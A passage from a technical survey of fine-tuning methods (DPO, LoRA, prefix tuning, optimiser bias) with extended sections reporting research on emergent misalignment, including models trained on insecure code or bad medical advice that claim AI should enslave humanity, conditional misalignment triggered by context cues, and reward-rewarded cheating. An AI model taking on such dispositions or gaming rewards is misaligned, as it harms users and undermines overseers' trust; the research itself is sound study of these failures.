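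Their reward model and policy may also have differed in more than simplicity. Both started from the same network, but the reward model had an extra layer that turned the finished text into a single number, while the policy's implicit reward has to come from token probabilities that sum to one at every step. The reward model could therefore have expressed rewards that no policy of that size implies, in which case the theorem about equal classes wouldn't apply.

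The sparse-reward theorem is closer to Swamy and colleagues' view, because it shows that a reward model can have an advantage without any misspecification. Shi and colleagues present it as support for the idea that simple rewards take fewer comparisons to learn.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) offers a further explanation based on coverage, meaning whether the comparisons include the kinds of answers the policy might come to give. Suppose the base model gives A and B 45% of the time each and C 10%, and the dataset only compares A with B. If A should become three times as likely as B, a policy with probabilities of 67.5%, 22.5% and 10% fits the data perfectly. So does a policy with 3%, 1% and 96%, because the DPO loss depends only on the ratio between A and B. The second policy has a KL of about 2.05 from the base model, compared with 0.12 for the first.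 Two-stage training computes the KL penalty on the policy's own answers, so it would penalise the second policy more heavily. The paper proves that DPO needs broader coverage than online methods for this reason.

Coverage can't be the whole explanation, though. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, the base model gives each of the three answers a third of the time and the dataset compares all three pairs, but DPO still makes the policy worse. Swamy and colleagues report that DPO with an explicit reverse-KL penalty still performs worse than fully online methods, and that their own online method kept its advantage when it used the same regularisation as the offline one.

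The remedy also depends on the explanation. Comparisons that include C would fix the coverage problem, even if the policy class stayed the same. More balanced comparisons would help in Gopalan and colleagues' example. In Shi and colleagues' symmetric example, the balance keeps DPO at t = 0, so comparing the bad answer with one good answer more often than with the other would make the bad answer rarer. A policy class that contains the target, or a separate reward model, would also help in that example.

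## How much do low-rank adapters and learned prompts narrow the class?

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods freeze the base model and train a small number of added parameters, usually a correction to the weights or a set of learned vectors that work like a prompt. These methods can reach fewer policies than full fine-tuning, but this only matters if the policies they exclude would have scored better on the training objective.

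### How LoRA works

Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying a list of numbers x, which represents a token in its context, by a matrix of weights W. LoRA leaves W alone and adds a correction:

W′ = W + γBA,

where γ is a fixed scaling factor. If W is 4096 by 4096 and the adapter has rank 16, A has 16 rows and 4096 columns, and B has 4096 rows and 16 columns. The layer then computes its output in three steps:

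1. Multiplying x by A reduces it to 16 numbers.
2. Multiplying those by B gives a list of 4096 numbers again.
3. The layer scales this list by γ and adds it to its usual output, Wx.

W has 16.8 million entries. Training changes only A and B, which together have 2 · 16 · 4096 = 131,072 entries, or 0.78% as many. B starts at zero, so the model begins training with exactly the base model's behaviour.

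The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its output can vary. The correction BA uses at most 16 features of the input and changes the output in at most 16 directions, while full fine-tuning could change all 4096. The limit applies to the change in the weights, and W′ itself usually still has rank 4096.

### A low rank can still mean a large change in behaviour

Suppose a model refuses whenever the output of some layer is far enough along a certain direction. A rank-1 adapter that pushes the output a long way in that direction on every prompt makes the model refuse everything. The rank doesn't limit how far the adapter can push, and rank-1 adapters have caused broad misbehaviour in some models.

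A high-rank change can also leave the policy unchanged. For example, reordering a layer's neurons along with their connections can change the weight matrix by a matrix of rank 4095. So the rank of a weight change doesn't measure how far the policy has moved. LoRA's class is too small only if no low-rank change produces the target or something close to it.

### How much rank is enough?

For a single linear layer, we can calculate exactly how much a low-rank adapter narrows the class. Let E be the difference between the target weights and the base weights. Its singular values measure how strongly it acts in each of its independent directions. The best correction of rank R removes the R largest singular values and leaves an error equal to the next largest. Suppose a layer of width 4096 passes its input through unchanged, and the target flips the sign of every number. All 4096 singular values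 of E are then 2, so the best rank-16 adapter corrects 16 directions and leaves an error of 2 in the other 4080.

Deeper networks need less adapter rank per layer. Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, proved that for L linear layers, each with an adapter of rank R, the smallest possible error is the (RL + 1)th singular value of E, the difference between the target matrix and the product of the frozen weight matrices. The adapters' ranks therefore add across layers. With 32 layers of width 4096, adapters of rank 128 can reproduce any linear target of that width.

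They extended this to networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Each layer of the target gets its own block of layers in the frozen network. In all but the last layer of a block, the proof raises the biases (constants that each layer adds to its output) so high that nothing is ever negative. The ReLUs then have no effect, the block behaves like a chain of linear layers, and the linear result applies. A rank of

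width × (depth of target / depth of frozen network)

is therefore enough. For a 32-layer network of width 4096 and a four-layer target of the same width, that is 512. The theorem assumes bounded inputs, trainable biases, and weight matrices that satisfy an invertibility condition, which random matrices meet with probability 1. In simulations with width 16 and a frozen network twice as deep as the target, the error came close to zero at rank 8, as predicted.

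The frozen network can even be random, so these adapters don't rely on anything it has learned. They need up to about twice as many trainable parameters as the target has in total. Ordinary fine-tuning of only the later layers can do worse, even with far more trainable parameters. Zeng and Lee show that if the first layer of a random network stays frozen, no setting of the later layers will exactly match even a one-layer target.

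For transformers, the architecture behind most language models, the theorem guarantees only that adapters of rank half the embedding size can turn any model into any other of the same size. With an embedding size of 4096, that rank is 2048, and an adapter for a square matrix has 16.8 million numbers, as many as the matrix itself. The proof also leaves out skip connections, which real language models use to carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged.

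These results don't show that rank 16 is too small in practice. The thresholds are sufficient but may not be necessary, and they are lower when the target's weights are already close to the base model's. In simulations with ReLU networks, gradient training found better low-rank adapters than the ones constructed in the proof. But training may also fail to find a suitable adapter when one exists. *Rank-Accuracy Trade-off for LoRA* (2026) points out that Zeng and Lee don't analyse any particular training method.

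### What a learned prefix can't change

An attention layer computes each token's output using that token and earlier ones. It computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for each token it uses. The better a key matches the query, the more weight that token's value gets in the output, and the weights sum to one.

*Prompt tuning*, as *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization* (2025) defines it, places a number of trainable vectors before the input, where the vectors for ordinary words would go. *Prefix tuning* gives every layer its own trainable keys and values, which compete with those of the real text. *Rethinking Efficient Tuning Methods from a Unified Perspective* (2023) derives the result:

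new output = (1 − λ) · original output + λ · output from the prefix,

where λ is the share of attention that the prefix takes.

Suppose at the end of "Where can I shoot a good photo?", a model gives 60% of its attention to "shoot", 20% to "photo" and 20% to the rest. If a prefix takes half the attention, these shares fall to 30%, 10% and 10%, so "shoot" still gets three times as much as "photo". The ratio depends only on the query and the keys of the two words, and the prefix changes neither. A LoRA adapter on the matrices that produce queries and keys could make "photo" get more attention than "shoot".

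*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) concludes from this that learned prefixes can't teach a model tasks that require new attention patterns. The restriction is exact for one layer with a given input. From the second layer on, though, earlier prefixes have already affected the inputs, so the queries and keys can differ from the base model's, and the ratios can change.

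*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) disputes the explanation that prefixes perform badly because of fixed attention patterns. It found that prefixes changed the attention patterns of language models considerably and still performed badly. But the measured change grew with the length of the prefix, which is what we would expect if longer prefixes took more attention away from the text. That would leave the ratios within a layer unchanged, so the experiment doesn't settle the question.

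Longer prefixes allow more policies, but they don't always work better. In *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), performance peaked at a prefix length of 200 for summarisation and 10 for turning tables into text, then fell slightly. A long prefix can behave almost exactly like a short one if its extra vectors receive almost no attention, so the fall probably comes from limited data or imperfect training rather than from the class. In the same paper, training only the input vectors worked considerably worse than training a prefix at every layer.

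### Prompts and weights as ways of conditioning

A written prompt conditions the base model on certain words being in certain places. Many useful conditions don't have this form. For instance, developers may want stories without violence, but no opening guarantees that the rest of a story is peaceful. Including a request for no violence in the prompt conditions the model on that request, and the text that usually follows such a request may still include a fight.

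Fine-tuning can condition on the property itself. Given a verifier that detects violence, reinforcement learning with a small KL penalty has a target close to the filtered model. With the right reward, the target can be almost any redistribution of probability among the outputs the base model might produce. Fine-tuning can even imitate a prompt by giving a very large reward to outputs that contain the prompt's words in the right places, but prompts have no comparable way to imitate every reward.

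This comparison assumes an unrestricted class and enough training. If the base model would earn the reward only once in a billion attempts, for example by writing down the factors of a huge number, a training run will almost never produce a success to reinforce. Even if successes are common, a low-rank adapter may be unable to represent the target.

Learned prompts allow more than written ones because their vectors needn't correspond to any words. But the base model still determines how the prompt affects later predictions. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) demonstrates this with models pretrained to predict flips of coins whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Say the new task only uses two coins, which land heads 20% and 80% of the time, and each series of flips uses one of them at random. The correct predictions, and those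 of an ideal pretrained model, are:

| Chance of another head | After one head | After ten heads in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Correct for the two coins | 68% | 80% |
| Pretrained model, no prompt | 67% | 92% |
| Pretrained model, prompted with two heads and two tails | 57% | 81% |

The prompt nearly corrects the prediction after ten heads but worsens the prediction after a single head. No series of flips can correct every prediction, because the model treats a prompt as evidence about one coin of unknown bias, and no such evidence would narrow the bias to exactly two values. In the paper's experiments, learned vectors improved predictions but couldn't fully adapt a model to a mixture of two coins either. Methods that changed the weights were more flexible because they could alter how the model learns from each flip.

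### Does LoRA match full fine-tuning?

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025; usually cited as Biderman et al., 2024) is an influential early study that compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics, using either about 100,000 instruction examples or about 20 billion tokens of running text. According to the summary in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026), LoRA at ranks 16 and 64 trailed full fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B with both kinds of data, and rank 256 closed the gap only for the instruction examples.

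The same work found that explaining 90% of the variance in full fine-tuning's weight changes required a rank 10 to 100 times that of a typical adapter. This is weaker evidence against LoRA than it sounds, because full fine-tuning has no constraint that would keep the rank low, and a very different weight change may produce almost the same policy.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reported results more favourable to LoRA. It compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, tuning the learning rate separately for each condition. On instruction and reasoning data, the loss fell at nearly the same pace for full fine-tuning and high-rank LoRA. Lower-rank LoRA kept up at first and then fell behind, and the higher the rank, the later this happened.

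Thinking Machines explains this by how much an adapter can store. Earlier research suggests that a network can store about two bits per parameter, and text typically carries about one bit per token. On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, rank-16 adapters on all layers have about 44 million trainable parameters, so by this estimate they could memorise about 88 million tokens. At rank 256, they have about 700 million parameters and could memorise about 1.4 billion tokens. The 20 billion tokens in the earlier comparison are about fourteen times what even the rank-256 adapters could memorise.

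The estimate fits the results on instruction data less well. If the 100,000 examples averaged 500 tokens, they would carry about 50 million bits, which should fit into a rank-16 adapter on a model of similar size. Yet the adapters of rank 16 and 64 trailed. Thinking Machines also notes that memorising a dataset takes more capacity than learning what generalises from it, so the adapters should have had capacity left over.

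Capacity in bits also differs from the range of functions a class contains. Flipping the sign of every number in a layer's output takes one short sentence to describe, but the change in that layer's weights has full rank. In these experiments, low-rank LoRA learned less per step, but its loss didn't reach a floor. Each run went through its data only once, so we can't tell how low the loss would eventually have gone.

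Adapter placement also mattered. In a transformer, feed-forward layers process each token separately and hold most of the parameters. Rank-128 adapters on these layers did better than rank-256 adapters on the attention layers, though both had about 0.25 billion trainable parameters. Zeng and Lee's proof puts its adapters mainly on attention matrices, so we can infer little from it about how quickly a training run would find the solution it shows to exist.

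In reinforcement learning on mathematics, LoRA matched the reward of full fine-tuning even at rank 1. Thinking Machines had expected this, because a reward at the end of an answer provides only roughly one bit of information. One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, which provides at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter on the Llama model has about three million trainable parameters. But the reward doesn't measure the variety of answers or behaviour outside mathematics.

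### How much of the gap is a poor learning rate?

Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was about ten times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning, so a comparison that uses one rate for both can make LoRA's class look too small. Large batches, which average over more examples in each step, also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning on a small dataset. Raising the rank didn't help, as it would have if the class had been too small. Thinking Machines instead suspects that the product BA is harder to train than W.

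LoRA and full fine-tuning take different paths from the start. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes LoRA as a compressor of gradients. While A is still close to its initial values, the change in W is the gradient that full fine-tuning would use, multiplied by AᵀA. This keeps only the part of the gradient that concerns the 16 features A happens to pick out.

Alderete and colleagues measured how much the learning rate matters for classifying prompts as safe or unsafe. They trained two 400-million-parameter models with the same pretraining data: an encoder, which reads the whole prompt at once, and a decoder, which reads from left to right like a chat model. Both trained on 29,095 prompts, with 15 repetitions of most conditions. They applied LoRA at rank 16 to every linear layer, which gave it about a fiftieth as many trainable parameters as full fine-tuning.

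The researchers first used conventional learning rates, which were ten times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning scored 2.1 percentage points higher on the encoder and about 2.7 higher on the decoder. A search over six rates then showed that both methods did best on the encoder at a quarter of their original rates. At those rates, LoRA scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%, well within the two-point margin the researchers had set in advance. Most of the change came from LoRA, which gained 1.9 points, while full fine-tuning lost 0.6.

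The rank stayed at 16 throughout, so the class already contained an equally accurate classifier, and on this measure the original gap came from optimisation. However, a gap that remains after a search over learning rates does not show that the class caused it, because it could still come from the batch size, the scaling or the length of training.

On the decoder, Alderete and colleagues closed the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning by changing the training objective so that the model also learned to write a one-sentence reason after its verdict. LoRA's accuracy rose by 4.0 points to 82.7%, and full fine-tuning's rose by 1.3 points to 82.6%, even though the reason comes too late to influence the verdict. Adding the same fixed sentence after every verdict didn't help. Some of LoRA's gain may only make up for a poor learning rate, since halving the rate raised its accuracy by 1.7 points without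 training on reasons.

In over 3,000 runs with LoRA and 20 of its variants, He and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the learning rate, which mattered more than other settings. Well-tuned LoRA matched or beat most of the variants. Some tasks may need even less freedom than LoRA allows. In *Beyond LoRA*, Cadenhead, McGee and colleagues (2026) fixed A so that training could change only a few columns of each weight matrix. This method remained competitive with other adapters of the same size across 14 datasets, though that doesn't show it matches full fine-tuning on all of them.

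### Equal scores, different models

Two models with similar accuracy can have very different weights. Alderete and colleagues describe a study by Shuttleworth et al. (2025), who trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on six classification tasks. LoRA at ranks from 1 to 64 came close to the accuracy of full fine-tuning, but it added strong new directions to the weight matrices, which Shuttleworth et al. call *intruder dimensions*.

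Intruder dimensions show up when one compares a weight matrix's singular directions before and after fine-tuning. Most directions in the new matrix have a close counterpart in the old one, but an intruder dimension is nearly at right angles to every old direction. If the old matrix is full-rank, it can't be exactly at right angles to all of them, because they span the whole space. But a direction that mixes 4096 old ones equally has a cosine similarity of only 1/64 with each.

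LoRA has to fit its whole correction into a few directions, so a strong correction can easily create a new dominant direction, or intruder dimension. Low rank doesn't make this inevitable, because an adapter could instead strengthen or weaken existing directions. Full fine-tuning can also produce intruder dimensions, since its class contains every model that LoRA can produce. So intruder dimensions don't show that LoRA's class lacks a good solution.

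He et al. cite *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* and Shuttleworth et al. as evidence that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning. According to Alderete et al., Shuttleworth et al. also showed that intruder dimensions cause forgetting. Both findings can be true if LoRA forgets less overall and intruder dimensions account for much of what it does forget.

Forgetting doesn't show up in accuracy on the training task, so researchers have to test for it on other data. Alderete and colleagues tested their classifiers on adversarial prompts (attempts to disguise a request) and on harmless prompts that look dangerous. Their results show how far models with similar scores can differ on unfamiliar prompts, though they didn't look for intruder dimensions. Accuracy here is the average of accuracy on safe prompts and accuracy on unsafe prompts, and all results use the original learning rates.

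| Classifier | Accuracy, familiar prompts | Accuracy, adversarial prompts | Harmless look-alikes flagged as unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, LoRA | 82.6% | 63.8% | 37.9% |
| Encoder, full | 84.6% | 69.6% | 27.1% |
| Decoder, verdict only, LoRA | 78.7% | 55.7% | 66.0% |
| Decoder, verdict only, full | 81.3% | 57.7% | 45.7% |
| Decoder, verdict and reason, LoRA | 82.7% | 69.0% | 29.1% |
| Decoder, verdict and reason, full | 82.6% | 68.7% | 34.2% |

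When the models gave only a verdict, LoRA and full fine-tuning differed by 2.6 points on familiar prompts and by 20 points in false alarms. When the models also gave a reason, the two methods were almost equal on the first two measures. They differed by five points in false alarms, but this may be chance, because results varied by as much as 13 to 18 points between repetitions. The LoRA encoder and the LoRA decoder with reasons also scored almost the same on familiar prompts. The encoder's false-alarm rate was nine points higher, which may also be chance.

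Learned prefixes can also cause damage outside their task, despite the limits on what they can do to attention. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) tested prefixes for a 48-layer Qwen model and found that they made it worse at predicting Wikipedia text. Removing a prefix from the first six layers brought these predictions back close to the base model's, and one prefix still kept most of its gain on the task. For that prefix, training had therefore missed a model that did nearly as well on the task with far less damage. A loss computed only on the task's data does little to favour such a model.

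## Which solution is reached when several fit the training data?

When several policies in the class fit the training data equally well, which one a run reaches depends on the starting model, the parameterisation (how the parameters enter the computation), and the optimiser (the rule that updates them).

### A model with two weights

Suppose a model computes a refusal score for each request by adding a if the request contains a weapon word and b if it shows an intent to harm. Every training example has both features, and training minimises the squared error between the score and 2, so any weights with a + b = 2 fit perfectly. The request "Where can I shoot a good photo?" contains a weapon word, "shoot", but shows no intent to harm. Its score is therefore a, which the training data do not determine.

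The table shows where training ends when the steps are very small. In the last two rows, training changes a number c, and b equals 3c.

| Start | Parameters | Steps | Final a | Final b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0, b = 0 | a and b | gradient descent | 1 | 1 |
| a = 0, b = 1.5 | a and b | gradient descent | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| a = 0, b = 0 | a and c | gradient descent | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| a = 0, b = 0 | a and c | equal steps for each parameter | 0.5 | 1.5 |

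All four runs search the same class and reach a loss of zero, but the score for the photography question differs by a factor of five. (Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, starts with roughly equal steps for each parameter.)

In a linear model like this one, gradient descent ends at the fitting solution nearest to its starting parameters. If it starts from zero, it reaches the solution with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared parameters). A LoRA correction starts at zero, so a small norm means a small change to the base model's weights. Deep networks only tend to reach nearby solutions, and a small change in their weights can still change their behaviour a lot.

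### Feature distortion

An early study of image classifiers, *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022), added a new output layer to pretrained networks and compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only that layer. Across ten datasets, full fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy on images like the training data, and linear probing averaged 83%. On images of a different kind, full fine-tuning averaged 59% and linear probing 66%. The hypothesis class for full fine-tuning contains every model that linear probing can produce, so full fine-tuning had missed a model in its own class that did better on the unfamiliar images.

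Linear probing and full fine-tuning can fit the same training data with different solutions. Suppose a model's first layer turns two inputs into one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and its output layer multiplies that feature by v. Pretraining has set b₁ = b₂ = 1, the correct answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂, and x₂ is zero in every training example. Linear probing trains only v and reaches v = 2, which is right for all inputs. Full fine-tuning from v = 0 raises v and b₁ together until their product is 2, at v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60. It never changes b₂, because x₂ is always zero in training, so the model computes 2x₁ + 1.25x₂.

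Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion, and they prove a general version for two-layer linear networks. Stopping early doesn't help; in the example, v is below 1.25 throughout training. Training the output layer first and then the whole network does help. In the example, the first step reaches v = 2, which already fits the training data, so the second step changes no weights. On the ten datasets, this two-step method beat full fine-tuning by 1 point on familiar images and 10 points on unfamiliar ones.

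Full fine-tuning did better than linear probing on the unfamiliar images when the pretrained features were poor or when those images were very similar to the familiar ones. Chat models also normally keep their pretrained output layer, which avoids the distortion caused by fitting a new one.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned chat models on coding tasks in which the answers contained security holes that the user hadn't asked for. According to Nature Asia (2026), in a Japanese summary of the group's later article in *Nature*, the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. One answer was that artificial intelligence should enslave humanity. The group named the effect emergent misalignment.

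Training on code wasn't enough to cause misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that Betley and colleagues saw none after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. But in *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that training on the educational data does make GPT-4.1 misaligned when the test questions contain cues from the training prompts.

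The insecure-code file contains no questions about boredom, money or politics, so a policy that writes insecure code and otherwise behaves like the original model would fit it as well as a broadly misaligned one. Training reached the broadly misaligned policy. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that a pre-registered survey of experts failed to predict this result.

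### How to get the narrow solution

Soligo and colleagues asked why fine-tuning doesn't teach a model only the task in the training data. They built new datasets on topics such as medicine and extreme sports. For each topic, GPT-4o wrote harmless questions, a subtly wrong answer to each, and a correct answer for comparison. They then trained models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on the wrong answers, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. For each run, a language model judged 400 answers to eight open-ended questions. Every model they tested became broadly misaligned.

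The researchers changed a single layer in the middle of a 48-layer Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. They used a rank-1 adapter, a rank-32 adapter and a steering vector, which is a list of 5,120 trainable numbers that the model adds to its internal state at that layer. They then looked for a narrow solution, meaning a model that gives bad medical advice but answers everything else normally.

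Mixing good advice on other subjects into the training data did not produce a model that was misaligned only on medical questions. Models still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice, and with less than that, they learned neither narrow nor broad misalignment well. Adding a KL penalty for departing from the original chat model on questions outside medicine did produce a narrowly misaligned model.

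| Training data | Bad advice on medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | about 60% | about 40% |
| The same, diluted 1:12 with good advice on other subjects | under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice, with the KL penalty elsewhere | up to 65% | 0% |

The class therefore contained a narrow solution. With weaker penalties, some models looked narrow but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the trained parameters. Repeating about four examples many times also produced a narrow rank-1 adapter, though it gave bad medical advice far less often. The adapter's position also mattered, since in layers 29 to 31 it sometimes learned a narrow solution, though again a weak one.

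### Why the general solution wins

Soligo and colleagues compared the efficiency of the two solutions on the bad medical advice alone, without the penalty. They defined efficiency as how low a training loss a solution reaches for a given parameter norm. To measure it, they scaled each solution's trained parameters by a range of factors and recorded the loss at each scale. The narrow solution typically needed a larger norm to reach its lowest loss, and that loss was still higher than the general solution's.

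Their measure of stability is how quickly the loss rises when they add noise to the trained parameters x:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y, where y is random and at right angles to x.

At ε = 0.1, for example, the parameters keep 99.5% of their original value and gain a small random component. At every noise level and in all three set-ups, the narrow solution's loss rose more than the general solution's. When the researchers removed the KL penalty and continued training a narrow model, it drifted back to the general solution, so the narrow solution was not stable without the penalty.

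Changing the learning-rate schedule doesn't seem to produce a better-aligned solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with five different learning-rate schedules. They found no run that was meaningfully better aligned than another while having an equal or lower training loss. All of these runs used LoRA, so they may have ended near the same solution.

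The general solution fit the training data better than the narrow one, since its loss was lower. In an unrestricted class, a narrow solution could match that loss exactly by copying the general model on medical questions and the original model on everything else. So either a change to one layer can't produce this combined policy, or training with the penalty didn't find it. An approximation gap may therefore explain part of the preference for general misalignment, but it probably doesn't explain all of it, since full fine-tuning also made models broadly misaligned.

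The general solution changed the original chat model's behaviour more than the narrow solution did, with about twice the KL divergence even on medical questions. It needed only a small parameter norm because a small change in that direction has a large effect. Soligo and colleagues found that, for the same norm, the general solution also changed predictions on ordinary pretraining text more than the narrow one did. They suspect that pretraining gives models an efficient representation of misalignment, but they ran no pretraining experiments. They also acknowledge that their measures have little theoretical grounding and that they haven't tested whether these can predict how a model will generalise.

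### Does the narrow solution lose because it has to detect its context?

A policy that gives bad advice only on medical questions has to recognise those questions. A policy that gives bad advice on every topic doesn't need this step, so it may be simpler for a reason unrelated to misalignment. Any behaviour trained on one topic might spread to others for the same reason.

Even rare failures of recognition can noticeably raise the narrow policy's loss. Suppose both policies normally give the training answer a probability of 0.5, but the narrow one fails to recognise 1% of the medical questions and gives the training answer a probability of only 0.001 on those. Its average loss rises by 0.01 · log(0.5/0.001) = 0.062. The general policy's loss would rise by the same amount if its probability for the training answer fell from 0.5 to 0.47 on every question.

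Language models can usually distinguish medical questions from others, but a small adapter may be unable to make much use of that distinction. A steering vector is the most extreme case, because the model adds the same vector to its activations whatever the question is. Any difference in behaviour between medical and other questions then has to come from how later layers process the addition.

A good control would replace the bad advice with a harmless trait. Researchers could pair the same medical questions with correct answers that always end in a proverb, for example. They would train one model on these answers alone and another on the same answers with the KL penalty on other subjects, then measure efficiency and stability as before. The proverbs would have to change the model's outputs about as much as the bad advice does. If the narrow proverb model were at the same disadvantage as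 the narrow medical one, the need to detect the context would be enough to explain the result. If its disadvantage were much smaller, the content would matter too.

The nearest published test seems to be by Dubiński and colleagues, though it doesn't include a harmless trait for comparison. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes that contained poison if the dish included fish and were normal otherwise. Any policy that fits this data has to detect fish. When 20% of the recipes were poisoned, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to questions that mentioned the sea, but none to ordinary questions. Its answers were misaligned 8.7% of the time in response to a remark about being bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% in response to a question about making quick money in the maritime industry.

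The model learned to detect references to the sea, but its harmful behaviour still spread from recipes to other subjects. This is consistent with the simplicity argument, because a fully narrow policy would have to detect recipes as well as fish, which is more complex than misbehaving whenever the sea comes up.

Dubiński and colleagues also got conditional behaviour by mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful chat. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25%. Mixing may have worked here and failed for Soligo and colleagues because code is much easier to tell from chat than medical advice is from other advice. However, Soligo and colleagues used a different model, and GPT-4o learned the condition even for recipes, where the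 harmful and harmless examples looked very similar.

The added difficulty of detecting the training context explains why a behaviour spreads to new contexts, but not which behaviours spread together. The models trained on bad medical advice also produced extremely sexist statements and claims that AI is superior to people, neither of which follows from giving wrong answers about medicine. These models must already associate bad advice with other kinds of bad behaviour.

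### How general is the general solution?

Emergent misalignment is weaker on prompts that are less like the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, took 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. They measured how far each prompt's representation in the original model lay from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts drew more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

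These correlations are between averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, and Li and colleagues show the layer with the best result, so the prediction for a single prompt would be weaker. In three of the four datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which may make harmful answers easier to give.

When Li and colleagues changed the format of the training data but kept the content, for example by turning medical advice into code, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. Soligo and colleagues had found that fine-tuning on different datasets changed models internally in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities above 0.8. In an Olmo model, Li and colleagues found a similarity of 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical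 advice made it more misaligned. "General misalignment" therefore seems to cover several solutions, and the training data influence which one a model reaches.

Apparent recovery from misalignment can be just as sensitive to the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. When the lengths were equal, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

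### RL's Razor

In these experiments, supervised training reached a solution that needed few parameters but was relatively far from the original model in behaviour. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs tends to reach solutions with a small KL divergence from the base model, even without a KL penalty.

Experiments compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and on a robot model trained to pick up a can. They tested dozens of settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs between performance on the new task and older skills. Reinforcement learning left the older skills almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning improved performance on the new task but weakened the older skills, most sharply when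 the new task was mathematics.

Shenfeld and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment, in which they could train to convergence. A network had to label handwritten digits as odd or even by outputting any digit of the right parity. If the network already outputs "4" when given a 4, it is correct without any change. Supervised labels might instead assign "0" to every even digit, which is equally correct but much further from the network's existing behaviour. The researchers measured how much the network forgot about an older task, recognising clothes. The KL divergence from the original network to the trained one, measured on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the best measure of change in the weights explained 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

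Supervised training on the correct labels calculated to be closest to the original network's answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a reinforcement-learned network also matched that network's trade-off. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore came from the solution it led to, which supervised training could also reach with the right labels.

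Four methods were compared on the science questions to find out which part of reinforcement learning matters. Two learned from the model's own outputs and two from fixed data, and one of each kind also used wrong answers as negative examples. Both methods that used the model's own outputs kept it closer to the base model than the fixed-data methods did, with or without negative examples.

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under regularity conditions and for a convex class, reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the perfect policy closest to the base model. In an unrestricted class, that policy is the filtered model. Ordinary gradient ascent in small steps can stay fairly close to the base model without reaching the closest policy. In the earlier example with two correct answers, it ended with A at 95% and B at 4%. That policy has a KL of 1.02 from the base model,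 compared with 0.86 for a policy that is correct equally often but keeps the base model's ratio of A to B. Training on a supervised dataset that always used B would move the model much farther, to a KL of 2.30.

Being close on the training task also doesn't guarantee safe behaviour elsewhere. Li and colleagues cite 2025 work in which reinforcement learning that rewarded cheating on tasks caused emergent misalignment.

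### Is it the data or the learning rate?

Chen and colleagues also credit training on the model's own outputs with reducing forgetting. They found that a lower learning rate in supervised training reduced forgetting too, but the model then learned less of the new task, even with more passes through the data.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute this explanation. They repeated experiments from both groups with lower learning rates and smaller batches, so that training took more, smaller steps in the same number of passes over the data. On a 97-question test of tool use, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 1.03 percentage points lower than with more aggressive settings, a difference of about one question, but kept 9.27 points more on older skills. Where Chen and colleagues had found the most forgetting from supervised training, Joshi and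 colleagues matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no loss of older skills.

In the same study, self-distillation, which trains a model on its own outputs to match a copy of itself that can see the demonstration, tolerated a wider range of settings than ordinary supervised training. With aggressive settings, however, the model still forgot a great deal. Training on the model's own outputs is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping old skills.

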